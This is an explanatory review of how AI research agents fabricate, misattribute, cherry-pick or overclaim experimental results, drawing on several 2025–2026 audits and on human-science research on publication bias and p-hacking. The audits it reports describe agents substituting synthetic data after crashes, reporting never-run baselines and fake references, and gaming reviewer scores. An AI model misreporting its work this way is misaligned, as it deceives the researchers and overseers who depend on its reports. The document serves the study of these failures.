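# Fabrication and overclaiming by AI research agents

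## What counts as gaming a research-quality reward?

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little or no human help. The software around the model, called the harness, provides the tools, which let the model read and write files, execute code and call other programs. The model repeatedly writes out a step of reasoning, takes an action such as launching a script, and reads the output, until it declares the job finished. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), a set of tests of academic honesty in such systems, describes this cycle as the common base of designs that otherwise differ a good deal.

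Over a whole project, the agent starts with an idea, writes and runs code, analyzes the output and writes a manuscript. Some systems also review the result. For example, The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI presented in 2024, puts its own manuscripts through simulated peer review (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*). Papers made this way are cheap. Yang and colleagues cite a system, FARS, that finished 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026, at an average cost of $1,040 each.

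### Why the score can come apart from the research

We can score a program by whether it passes its tests and a chess engine by whether it wins, but we have no comparable procedure for determining whether a manuscript's finding is true and valuable. Somebody has to read the code, rerun the experiment and try the method on other data, and the value of an idea may stay unclear for years. *ReviewRL* (Zeng et al., 2025), which trains a language model to write reviews, calls paper reviewing a non-verifiable problem in which only the numerical rating allows a partial check. That check compares the model's rating with the ratings of human reviewers, who may have misjudged the paper.

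Developers reward stand-ins for research quality, such as a gain on a benchmark, a statistically significant difference, or a high mark from an automated reviewer. These usually accompany good research but can occur without it. "Reward" here means any score that training, or selection among attempts, pushes an agent to raise. Reward hacking means raising that score without doing what it was meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising machine behaviour, illustrates the problem with a household robot. Its owner wants everything put where it belongs, but the robot's reward depends only on visible clutter, so hiding things under tables earns the same score as putting them away.

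How an agent can game a research-quality reward depends on what the scorer receives. If it receives only the agent's report, sound and unsound work that produce the same report get the same score. An edit that improves the report without changing the work then raises the score as much as a real improvement with the same effect on the report. The edit also tends to be much faster, since changing a sentence takes seconds and a new set of runs may take a day.

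The effect of the missing *w* can be partly measured. Liu and colleagues cite an audit by Luo and colleagues in which a checker judged 53.7% of cases correctly with only the manuscript, and 81.5% when it also had the files the work had left behind. The auditors constructed these cases for the audit, so the figures are weak evidence of how common flawed papers are. They suggest, however, that much of the relevant evidence never reaches the manuscript. Liu and colleagues also cite experiments in which rewording a paper without changing its content changed the score an AI reviewer gave it.

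Organisations that use agents' reports are often in the same position as a checker that sees only the manuscript. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) observes that readers of these reports often never see the code, logs or intermediate files. The incentive is not new, since journals that prefer positive findings produce publication bias in human research in a similar way.

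### One null result, misreported

An invented experiment helps distinguish the varieties. An agent has a new method for training an image classifier. It trains the classifier five times with this method and five times with the standard method, the baseline, using a different seed each time (the number that fixes the random starting point and the order of the data). Accuracy on the test images, in per cent, is as follows.

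| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| New method | 70.1 | 72.3 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 71.0 |

The new method falls 0.1 points short, but its results vary by 2.2 points across seeds, so an honest paper would report no detectable difference on this dataset.

Fabrication is reporting data, results or experiments that don't exist. For example, an agent might report 73.4% accuracy when no run produced that figure, or describe an ablation (a rerun with one component removed to see whether it matters) that it never ran. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting integrity violations in agents' records, classifies both as result fabrication, along with logs that an agent typed by hand and presented as computed.

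Misattribution is reporting a real number under the wrong label. For example, a paper might report 73.8% as the test accuracy when the logs show that 73.8% was the accuracy on the validation images the agent used for tuning. Alfaqeeh and colleagues apply the idea to any value that belongs to a different experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic, such as a standard deviation reported as a mean. Misattribution is harder to catch than an invented figure because someone who searches the agent's files for the number will find it.

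An agent can report selectively without stating a false number. The agent reports only seed 2, the best of five, compares its 72.3% with the baseline's mean of 71.1%, and claims a gain of 1.2 points. The new method's results have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a method no better than the baseline should still show a gain of about one point by chance. The definition in *RIDAR* also covers a paper that prints all the results but leaves the bad ones out of its conclusion, so an abstract based on seed 2 would still count as selective reporting if an appendix listed all five seeds.

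P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Our agent finds no significant difference overall, so it compares the methods on bicycles only, then on dark images, then with another metric, and stops when it finds a significant difference. It then reports that result as if it were the only comparison it had made. With twenty independent comparisons and no real effect, the probability of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

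An agent can overclaim even when every number in its results table is correct. For example, an agent reports all ten accuracies and concludes that its method "matches the standard approach across vision tasks and is more robust", though it tested only one dataset and did not measure robustness. Siow and colleagues call this contribution inflation, a term that also covers hiding a limitation that matters to the conclusion.

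The last kind changes the experiment's constraints. For example, a task might allow ten passes through the training data per run. The agent gives its own method thirty, leaves the baseline at ten, and gets 73.0%. The run is real and logged, and the number is correctly labelled, but the comparison no longer tests the method. Siow and colleagues distinguish breaking an explicit limit from changing the design after seeing the results to favour the outcome. They add that disclosing a late change does not make it part of the original plan.

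Real cases overlap, so *RIDAR* sorts them by checking the agent's paper against the records. If the paper describes a run that left no trace, the case is fabrication. If a run exists but its records contradict the description, the agent has misdescribed real work, and most misattribution would fall here. If the records neither support nor contradict a claim, it counts as inflation. The classification doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to do.

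### Three pressures, one paper

At least three pressures could lead an agent to report only seed 2 in a paper, and a reader can't tell from the paper which one did.

Developers can train a model on the score, adjusting the model itself so that whatever earned high marks becomes more likely. The resulting habit can persist even when nobody is scoring the work. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes an example with two models. Developers trained CycleReviewer to imitate the scores of human reviewers, and used its scores as the reward for CycleResearcher, which writes manuscripts. If CycleReviewer gives higher scores to clear gains than to null results, CycleResearcher can learn to report clear gains, either by improving the experiments or by making them look better than they are.

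Selection while the system runs doesn't change the model. The system produces many runs or drafts, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. If one draft in twenty has a bug that inflates its result, a batch of twenty contains at least one such draft about 64% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the twenty comparisons above. Inflated results make a draft more likely to be selected, so selection can introduce bias even when no draft contains a dishonest step. An automated reviewer that sends comments back for revision creates a different risk, because the system can respond to a request for a missing ablation by inventing one.

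Prompts can also push agents towards undisclosed fabrication, even without a score. Yang and colleagues gave seven models three tasks in which the data file was empty or badly insufficient, so the only proper answer was to say so. They ran each model on each task three times under each of two prompts. One prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before the report was complete, and the other omitted these orders. Agents made up data without disclosing it in 13 of 63 runs (20.6%) with the orders and in 2 of 63 (3.2%) without them. The orders mainly affected whether agents disclosed the synthetic data, since the number of runs completed with such data was almost the same under both prompts (36 with the orders and 35 without).

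Yang and colleagues attribute the remainder to training that favours carrying on over stopping. That is plausible, but their experiment varied the prompt and not the training, so it cannot show whether they are right. The same model also nearly always made the same choice about synthesising data when it repeated a task, so the 63 runs are closer to 21 independent cases.

The distinction matters mostly because each cause calls for a different response. If the prompt orders the agent to finish no matter what, removing that order takes an afternoon. If the cause is selection, someone has to count the drafts and runs the system discarded. If the cause is a habit learned in training, the model may need to be retrained with a different reward. Evidence that a prompt caused misreporting in one system does not show that training caused it in another.

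### Error and intent

An agent can also write the same bad paper by mistake. A plotting script might read the wrong column, a restarted job might overwrite a log, or the model might write 72.3 instead of 71.0 when summarizing several hundred lines of output. These errors become gaming only when rewarding them makes them more frequent.

A wrong number by itself rarely shows which of these happened. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators could find no source for a value, they recorded it as "not found" rather than fabricated, since the agent may have computed the value and not saved it. The direction of the errors is a somewhat better clue. Honest mistakes should hurt the method about as often as they help it, so a long run of errors that all favour the method suggests some pressure toward favourable results. It does not show intent, because selection among drafts will leave a one-sided set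 of errors even when the bugs are innocent.

Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did, give better evidence of intent. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a retailer set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, which makes it hard to tell whether advertising drives sales or follows them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised a suitable remedy in a code comment, dropped it, and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. The agent had plainly expressed the relevant doubt before it made the claim. Whether it "knew" the claim was unsound is harder to establish because, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note from earlier research, a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that led to its answer. Changing one pressure and checking whether the behaviour changes, as in the test of the two prompts, seems sounder than inferring motives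 from a transcript, though it identifies a cause rather than an intention.

Researchers disagree on whether the definitions should mention intent. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts omitting core limitations as a failure whether an agent does it "deliberately or carelessly". *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test, under which reward hacking in an agent-written paper would mean deceiving the verifier into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result.

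In their own two case studies, the agents began with marketable claims but gave them up for negative results, even though seven of eleven people surveyed thought the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick. Some collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early was itself similar to reward hacking. They have a point under the broader definition used here, because a hasty null result is also an easy way to score well if the scorer rewards caution. Two papers cannot show how often agents behave this well, but they show that agents do not always insist on a positive finding.

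This section covers agents that misreport without being asked to. Helping a user who wants to commit fraud is a different problem, mainly a failure to refuse. In a 2026 test of 13 language models with requests ranging from curiosity to blatant fraud, xAI's Grok offered a "completely fictional" paper while Anthropic's Claude usually pushed back, according to Semafor's summary of a report in *Nature*.

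An intermediate case is a colleague who pressures the model. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 model variants on requests that involved misconduct, with and without a message from a named senior co-author or principal investigator urging the model to go along. With the message, the average score on those tasks fell from 74.8 to 68.8 out of 100. The models answered multiple-choice questions, so the scores reflect how they judge someone else's proposal, not how an agent reports its own experiment.

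## What does human science show about rewarding results?

Human scientists have long worked under rewards that depend on how their results look. Journals prefer positive findings, and hiring committees and funders look at journal papers, so an experiment that finds nothing helps a career less than one that finds an effect. The resulting surplus of positive findings in print is called publication bias. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, mention that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had until recently refused to publish failed replications of novel studies it had published. Many researchers don't submit their null results. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* cites a finding that when journals accept a study's plan before anyone collects data, the resulting papers report negative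 results much more often than the general literature does.

Psychologists say that unreported studies are in the "file drawer." *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, a 1979 paper, describes the extreme case in which no effect in the field is real, the journals contain the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance, and the other 95% stay in the drawers. The literature would then be entirely wrong even if every published paper accurately reported a competent experiment.

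### Many tries at one result

P-hacking can leave null results unreported within a single study, as the file drawer does across a field. When there is no real effect, k independent tests at significance level α produce at least one false positive with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. At α = 0.05, this probability is about 51% for fourteen tests and, as calculated earlier, 64% for twenty.

Analyses of the same data are rarely independent, so the formula overstates the risk for a given number of tests. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated the risk by simulation. They drew 15,000 random samples with no real effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counted how often a flexible researcher would find p < 0.05. A researcher who measured two related outcomes, and could report either one or their average, got a false positive 9.5% of the time (three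 independent tests would give 14%). The rate was 7.7% for a researcher who added ten observations per group and retested when the first test failed, 11.7% for one who could choose to control for gender, and 12.6% for one who could drop one of three experimental conditions. A researcher who used all four methods got a false positive 60.7% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues also demonstrated this with an experiment. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, and the analysis found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040). The participants were real and the reported statistics were correct. Simmons and colleagues attribute such results to ambiguity about which analysis is right, combined with the desire for a statistically significant result, and they assume that most researchers try to be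 honest.

The 60.7% figure applies to one set of choices. In *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020) found that combining several ways of cleaning reaction-time data raised the false-positive rate to 17%, though they note that researchers make further choices later in the analysis.

A researcher who finds something unexpected can also rewrite the introduction to make it seem that the paper predicted the result. Kerr named this practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for hypothesising after the results are known. HARKing hides how many tests were run, because a test presented as planned looks like the only one. Researchers disagree about how much damage it does. *The Costs of HARKing* argues that it is premature to blame the practice for low replication rates, partly because reviewers and readers can judge a hypothesis against public materials and data.

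### How many positive findings are true?

A false-positive rate doesn't tell a reader how likely a given positive finding is to be true. That also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the share of positive findings that are true as

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

where PPV stands for positive predictive value, R is the number of true hypotheses tested for each false one, and 1 − β is power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists.

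If researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true (R = 0.1), with power of 0.8, they detect 80 of the true ones. At α = 0.05 they also flag 50 of the 1,000 false ones, so 80 of 130 positive findings are true, or about 62%. If they instead try each hypothesis fourteen ways and report any success, the effective α rises to 0.51, about 510 false hypotheses pass, and the share of true findings drops to about 14%. A reported discovery is then only slightly more likely to be true than a hypothesis picked at random, which has a 9% chance.

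The 14% figure is slightly too low because it holds power fixed, when fourteen tries would also catch more of the real effects. Ioannidis's separate formula for several independent studies of one question allows for this, and it gives about 16% for fourteen studies. Real effects were already fairly easy to detect, so extra tries mostly add false positives.

Ioannidis also models bias, as the proportion u of analyses that should have produced no finding but are reported as findings anyway. With the same R and power, and α back at 0.05, a u of 0.1 lowers the share of reported findings that are true from 62% to 36%. The calculation is the same whether the extra positives come from p-hacking, a convenient bug or invented data. His 2005 list of fields at risk included those where methods are still experimental and only the "best" results get reported, with artificial intelligence as the example.

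The title of Ioannidis's paper overstates what his formula can prove. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique published under the same main title, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular because the model assumes that studies provide very little evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that their methods and results were practically identical to his own, and that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, depending on the type of study. Much of the disagreement is about the formula's inputs. Nobody knows R for any field with much confidence, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than any particular percentage.

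### What scientists admit

Most evidence on how often scientists fabricate or falsify data comes from surveys. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled earlier surveys and estimated that 1.97% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 4.45%). When the question used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the figure was 1.06%. About 14% said they knew of a colleague who had done it, although several respondents may have had the same colleague in mind. Fanelli considers the self-reported rates too low, because scientists have strong reasons to deny fraud and almost no reason to admit to fraud they didn't commit.

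A larger Dutch survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, used a questioning method that protects individual respondents. From 6,813 responses, it estimated that 4.3% of respondents had committed fabrication and 4.2% falsification over just three years.

Practices short of fraud are far more common than fraud. John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed over 2,000 American psychologists. In the control group, 63% admitted leaving some of a study's outcome measures out of a paper, 56% had decided whether to collect more data after checking for significance, and 46% had reported only the studies that "worked". Only 0.6% admitted falsifying data. People who admitted a practice usually thought it defensible. They told a second group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group, 35%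 admitted reporting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it (HARKing), compared with 27% of the control group.

These numbers depend on how the question is worded. Fiedler and Schwarz worded the survey differently in Germany and put the prevalence of omitting outcome measures below 10%, while Agnoli and colleagues repeated the original survey in Italy and got 48%. The surveys also count people who have ever done something, not papers affected by it. Fanelli's 2% is not comparable to the 20.6% of runs in which Yang and colleagues' agents made up data without saying so, because that study used tasks designed to elicit fabrication and counted each run separately.

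The Dutch survey gives some indication of which incentives matter. Researchers under more publication pressure were more likely to engage often in questionable practices (odds ratio 1.22), and those who expected reviewers to detect misconduct were less likely to commit it (odds ratio 0.62). Both findings are correlations. John and her co-authors feared that questionable practices add to the pressure by producing "unrealistically elegant results" that honest colleagues struggle to match (quoted by the British Psychological Society).

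### Falling standards without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath argue that standards can fall even if no scientist responds to these incentives. They simulated 100 labs that never cheat. Each lab has an effort level e, from 1 to 100, that represents everything it does to avoid false positives. More effort slows research, so the probability that a lab starts a new study in a given time step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. Its false-positive rate is W / (1 + (1 − W)e), where W is its statistical power. One in ten new hypotheses is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

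With power fixed at 0.8, these equations give the following output for labs that do only new research.

| Effort | Studies per 100 steps | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting value) | 62 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

After each step, an old lab closes and a new one replaces it. The new lab copies the methods of the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs, with small random changes. Labs that are slightly less careful publish more, so more new labs copy them. Over a million steps, effort falls sharply and the false-positive rate rises towards the value in the bottom row of the table.

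In the simulation, replication slowed the decline in effort but did not prevent it. A lab lost 100 times the value of a paper whenever another lab failed to replicate its result, and effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications. Careful labs could do better on average under these rules. But some careless labs escaped detection by luck and had the highest scores of all, and new labs copied the top scorers.

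Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a bug. When labs could vary how often they replicated, the original code used the starting rate instead of each lab's own. In the corrected version, replication dominates almost completely for a while, but the replications are low-effort, and careless new research eventually dominates again. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in a 2023 correction and kept their conclusions.

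A simulation can show that this mechanism is possible, but not that it explains real science. Smaldino and McElreath's historical evidence is that statistical power to detect small effects in the social and behavioural sciences averaged about 0.24 across 44 reviews covering 1960 to 2011, and showed no sign of improving despite decades of complaints. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would tight budgets or poor statistical training. They also acknowledge that careers depend on more than paper counts, which may be why plenty of good science survives.

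### Does the parallel hold for agents?

Selection of this kind needs variation, consequences and inheritance. An agent system produces varied drafts and keeps the one that scores best. Whether it also has inheritance depends on its design. A system that writes twenty papers, keeps the best and starts afresh has a file-drawer problem, because the other nineteen go unreported, but its methods don't deteriorate from one project to the next. If the winning code or draft becomes the starting point for the next round, or if developers train the model on the winners, whatever raised the score carries over, including careless methods. This is an inference from a model of labs, not a measurement of agent systems. The comparison doesn't depend on agents having intentions, because the simulated labs had none. Selection can act faster in agent systems, since a search loop can go through many generations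 in a day, while a lab's habits spread as its students start their own labs.

Cheap attempts make the problem worse whenever the score rewards the best result. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, counted 6,912 ways to analyse a single brain-imaging experiment using strategies from the published literature. Few people would have the patience to try even a hundred of them, but an agent could. Ninety independent tests at α = 0.05 are enough for a 99% chance of a false positive. (That an agent could do this is not evidence that it does.)

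But experiments that are easy to run are also easy to check. Suppose a finding emerged from fourteen tries and has a 14% chance of being true. If it then passes one test on new data, with the analysis fixed in advance, the chance rises to about 71%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make the same general case for replication in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless labs survived because some of them escaped the checks. An operator whose agents run small computational experiments can check every result, but one whose agents use a wet lab or train large models probably can't.

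An agent's lack of a career is only a partial safeguard against shading results. It has no tenure case or favourite theory to defend, so it lacks some human motives for doing so. Changing what an agent is rewarded for is also easier than reforming a profession, which requires universities, funders and journals to change together. But an agent has no reputation to lose, so the fear of exposure that may restrain some human scientists has no obvious counterpart unless developers build a penalty into the reward. Rewarding results can also select for shading even in an agent that has no ambition.

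The clearest advantage AI agents have over human scientists is that a harness can record every test they run. A human scientist's abandoned analyses mostly survive in memory, if anywhere, and tools such as statcheck and GRIM can only detect inconsistencies in the published numbers. If a reader knows that an agent ran 14 tests, a standard correction is to require p < 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, for each test, which brings the overall false-positive risk back to about 5%.

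This works only if the log is complete and the agent cannot edit it. Even then, an agent that looks at the data before choosing its one analysis will leave a log with k = 1, although different data would have led it to a different test. An operator can also run the whole system twenty times, publish the best paper with a complete log of that run, and leave the other nineteen runs unreported.

Agreement between two copies of one model is also weaker evidence than agreement between two human labs, because the copies may well make the same mistake, whereas labs with different training tend to make different ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a model that repeated a task nearly always made the same decision about synthesising data. The 71% above assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's.

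## Do automated research systems report experiments they never ran?

They do. Since early 2025, four groups have checked agents' papers against the work behind them, and each reported made-up results. How often this happens is much harder to say. Published rates range from 5% to 80%, partly because the groups counted differently.

### An early system

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested The AI Scientist. They ran it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They gave it a working program that predicts film ratings and two ideas for experiments. The system added ten ideas of its own. It had up to five attempts at editing the program for each idea.

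In Beel and colleagues' evaluation, experiments for five of the twelve ideas never ran because the system could not fix its own coding errors. It wrote no papers about those five, so it did not invent results for the failed experiments. It wrote papers about the other seven, and the researchers found incorrect or hallucinated numbers in four of them, including settings and performance figures. Their count does not separate invented numbers from miscopied ones, so they found fabrication in at most four of the seven papers.

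One experiment never varied the setting it was meant to test. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by splitting the data into k parts and training k times, each time holding back a different part for testing. One of the supplied ideas, e-fold cross-validation, is designed to save computation by choosing a number, e, to replace the fixed k. The experiment was supposed to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the system left e at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison, and its results made the e-fold version look superior. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because the method can save energy but can't improve performance.

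This looks like a programming mistake, since the run was real and nothing suggests that the system made up its output. But a paper that presented the run as a comparison of four settings would still describe an experiment that never took place, and a reader without the code could not tell. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, mostly for fair reasons such as relying on a single small dataset, but it missed the serious errors.

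### How a failed run becomes a result

In the next audit, crashes did lead to invented results. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at machine-learning conferences. To test experiments, they gave ten hand-picked tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, then graded the agent's work by reading its code and logs. In eight of the ten tasks, these judges found that the reported results came from synthesised or placeholder data rather than from running the experiment.

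The abstract's claim that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results "in 80% of the cases" matches this count. With only ten tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 44% to 97%. That still shows the problem was common for this agent on tasks of this kind.

Chen and colleagues traced one of the invalid papers through the logs. A human reviewer thought the paper's R² values were unrealistic (R² measures how much of the variation in the data a model explains), and the judge spotted the problem in the code. The logs showed that the agent had tried to run the experiment, failed, and then generated simulated results instead.

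Other cases started similarly, when a program crashed or the agent couldn't install software it needed. The agent then substituted synthetic results when it should have stopped or reported the failure. Programmers often use placeholder values to test the rest of a program before the real values are ready. This becomes a problem when a placeholder reaches the results table without a label.

A system's design can make this worse. Chen and colleagues' harness, MLR-Agent, runs experiments and writes papers in separate stages. The writing stage receives a report, figures and a log of commands, and in some tests a different model did the writing. If the experiment stage made up its results, the writing model could copy every number correctly and still produce a paper about an experiment that never happened.

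Claude Code continued to fabricate results even when its instructions told it not to. Chen and colleagues suspect that it had learned to prefer output that looks complete and free of errors. This is a guess, as is Yang and colleagues' similar explanation. Chen and colleagues also suggest that some of the ideas were not feasible with the resources available. The system did not check feasibility before the experiments began, so an agent could be given a plan that it could not complete honestly.

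In a second analysis, human reviewers checked the judges' findings on ten papers from MLR-Agent and ten from The AI Scientist-v2, a later version of Sakana's system. Both systems used OpenAI's o4-mini as their main model. More than half of each system's papers, and almost all of those from The AI Scientist-v2, contained "faked experimental results", meaning data or outcomes that the agent had made up or experiments that it had never performed. The same was true of methods that a paper described but the code did not contain, such as reinforcement learning. The reviewers looked only at problems that a judge had already flagged, so they could remove false alarms but would not have found cases that both judges missed.

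### The audits of 2026

Later audits cover newer models and many more papers. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple harness, ResearchArena, that gives an agent short guidelines and lets it run a whole project alone. They tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent completed three projects in each of 13 fields of computer science, from compiler design to computer vision, producing 39 papers per agent and 117 in all.

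Two of the researchers checked every paper against its code, logs and result files. They also had reviews from all three agents, which had read-only access to the same files. The researchers recorded a mismatch if a number in the paper differed from the files, or if the paper described a component or setting that the code did not have. They counted fake references separately.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
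|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that contradict their own files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with fake references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments planned per project | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Hours spent per project | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on its projects. In some papers it invented results, and in others it reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code fabricated results less often, typically after an experiment had failed, a pattern Chen and colleagues also saw with an older model. Codex planned about half as many experiments as Claude Code and often described its papers as pilot studies. This kept its papers accurate, but Zhang and colleagues judged that 41% of them had too little experimental evidence.

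An agent that promises less may fabricate less, because fewer of its promised results are missing. Three agents are too few to test that idea, because they also differ in their training and in the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues repeated some of Codex's projects on more powerful machines. The review scores did not improve, so they concluded that computing power was not the bottleneck. But Codex rarely misreported its results even on the original machines, so this test provides little evidence about whether more computing power would reduce fabrication by the other two agents.

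The papers alone gave a misleading picture of which agent to trust. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10 and Codex 4.93, although about six times as many of Claude Code's papers contradicted their files. The same reviewer gave human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference an average of 5.42, about the same as Claude Code's.

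The other large audit covers FARS, the system whose first 100 papers were discussed earlier. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who developed the system at the company Analemma, describe a public run that produced 166 papers in 417 hours. As safeguards, the harness gives the agent one planned experiment at a time and checks that its output is complete, and the writing stage compares the numbers in the draft with the saved results.

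Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers to review the papers, and 55 of them wrote 282 usable reviews covering 140 papers. The reviewers had each paper's code, logs and raw output, and had to check its claims for eight kinds of problem. One was fabricated or unverifiable results, meaning numbers that contradict the logs or that nobody can trace to any file. This category also included reporting results from a more favourable configuration than the one the paper describes, which is closer to selective reporting. Another was methods or baselines that do not exist or differ materially from the code.

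Reviewers recorded a formal integrity violation in 47 reviews (16.7%), affecting 39 papers (27.9%). Only 21 reviews (7.4%) mentioned fabricated results, including 16 of the 47 that recorded a violation. Twenty-two reviews mentioned invented or misdescribed methods and baselines, including 20 of the 47. A language model sorted the reviewers' comments into these categories, so the smaller counts depend partly on how it classified them. Still, some fabricated results reached finished papers despite the safeguards.

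The developers organised this audit, two of them are listed as reviewers, and the volunteers chose which papers to review, so it was not independent. However, Analemma kept its weak papers and failed projects and released the papers with nearly all of the reviews, so outsiders can repeat the checks.

### Why the rates are not comparable

Put side by side, the four audits might seem to rank the systems.

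| Audit | Model running the experiments | Who checked | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | GPT-4o | The researchers | Incorrect or hallucinated numbers | 4 of 7 papers |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Two LLM judges | Results from synthesised or placeholder data | 8 of 10 tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, K2.5 | Two researchers per paper, with agents' reviews | Numbers or settings that contradict the files | 5%, 31%, 77% of papers |
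| Tang and colleagues | Not named | 55 volunteers | Any of eight problems, if serious enough | 27.9% of papers |

Each row measures something different. If an agent's experiment crashes and the agent writes a script that saves random accuracies to the results file, Chen and colleagues' judges would count this as synthesised data. In ResearchArena, the numbers in the paper would match the results file, so a checker would find the problem only by reading the code and noticing that it never trains a model. If another agent runs its experiment properly but misstates one training setting in the paper, ResearchArena would count that as a mismatch, although all the results are real. Neither definition is stricter in every case, so no adjustment can convert one rate into the other.

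The rules for references also differ. Zhang and colleagues counted a reference as fake if its bibliographic details were wrong, even if the cited paper existed. Tang and colleagues told their reviewers to allow a wrong author name or year if the paper was otherwise correctly identified. This difference could explain much of the gap between the 36% of Claude Code's papers with fake references and the 5.7% of FARS reviews that mentioned hallucinated citations.

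Even within the one set of papers covered by the FARS reviews, the highest rate is nearly eight times the lowest, depending on the definition. The rate is 5.7% if we count only reviews that mention fabricated results and record a violation, 16.7% if we count every review with a formal violation, and 44.0% if we count every review that describes any of the eight problems.

Fabrication rates also depend on whether they are measured per number or per paper. If each number in a paper has a 1% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a paper with 50 numbers has a 39% chance of containing at least one invented number. A 1% rate per number and a 39% rate per paper could therefore describe the same papers. The per-paper rate also hides severity, because an otherwise sound paper with one invented number counts the same as a paper with no real experiment behind it.

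The misreporting rate can also depend on the denominator. The AI Scientist misreported numbers in 57% of the papers it finished but only 33% of the projects it started, because five projects crashed and produced no paper. A system that always produces a paper has more opportunities to fabricate than one that sometimes stops without writing one.

In *MLR-Bench*, the human reviewers mainly read the papers, and they found fewer invented results than the LLM judges, which had the code and logs. The judges sometimes disagreed with each other. Scoring soundness out of ten, Gemini gave papers by The AI Scientist-v2 an average of 5.0 and those by MLR-Agent 2.0, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6 respectively. Claude had also run MLR-Agent's experiments, so it may have favoured its own work, though the scores alone are not enough to establish this.

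*Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) found a similar split when three language models scored 75 papers from five systems. Gemini's and Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings), but GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of only about 0.32 with each of theirs. The scores measured quality, not fabrication, so they are only indirect evidence that replacing one LLM judge with another could change a fabrication rate considerably.

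Human checkers with the same files may also reach different conclusions. The FARS audit recorded 47 violations across 39 papers, so at most eight papers had violations reported by more than one reviewer, although 95 papers had at least two reviewers. Some of the flagged papers may have had only one reviewer, but a second reviewer probably often missed or excused what the first had found. Analemma also had people check three papers for integrity problems before submitting them to a public archive. A volunteer had raised an integrity concern about one of the three.

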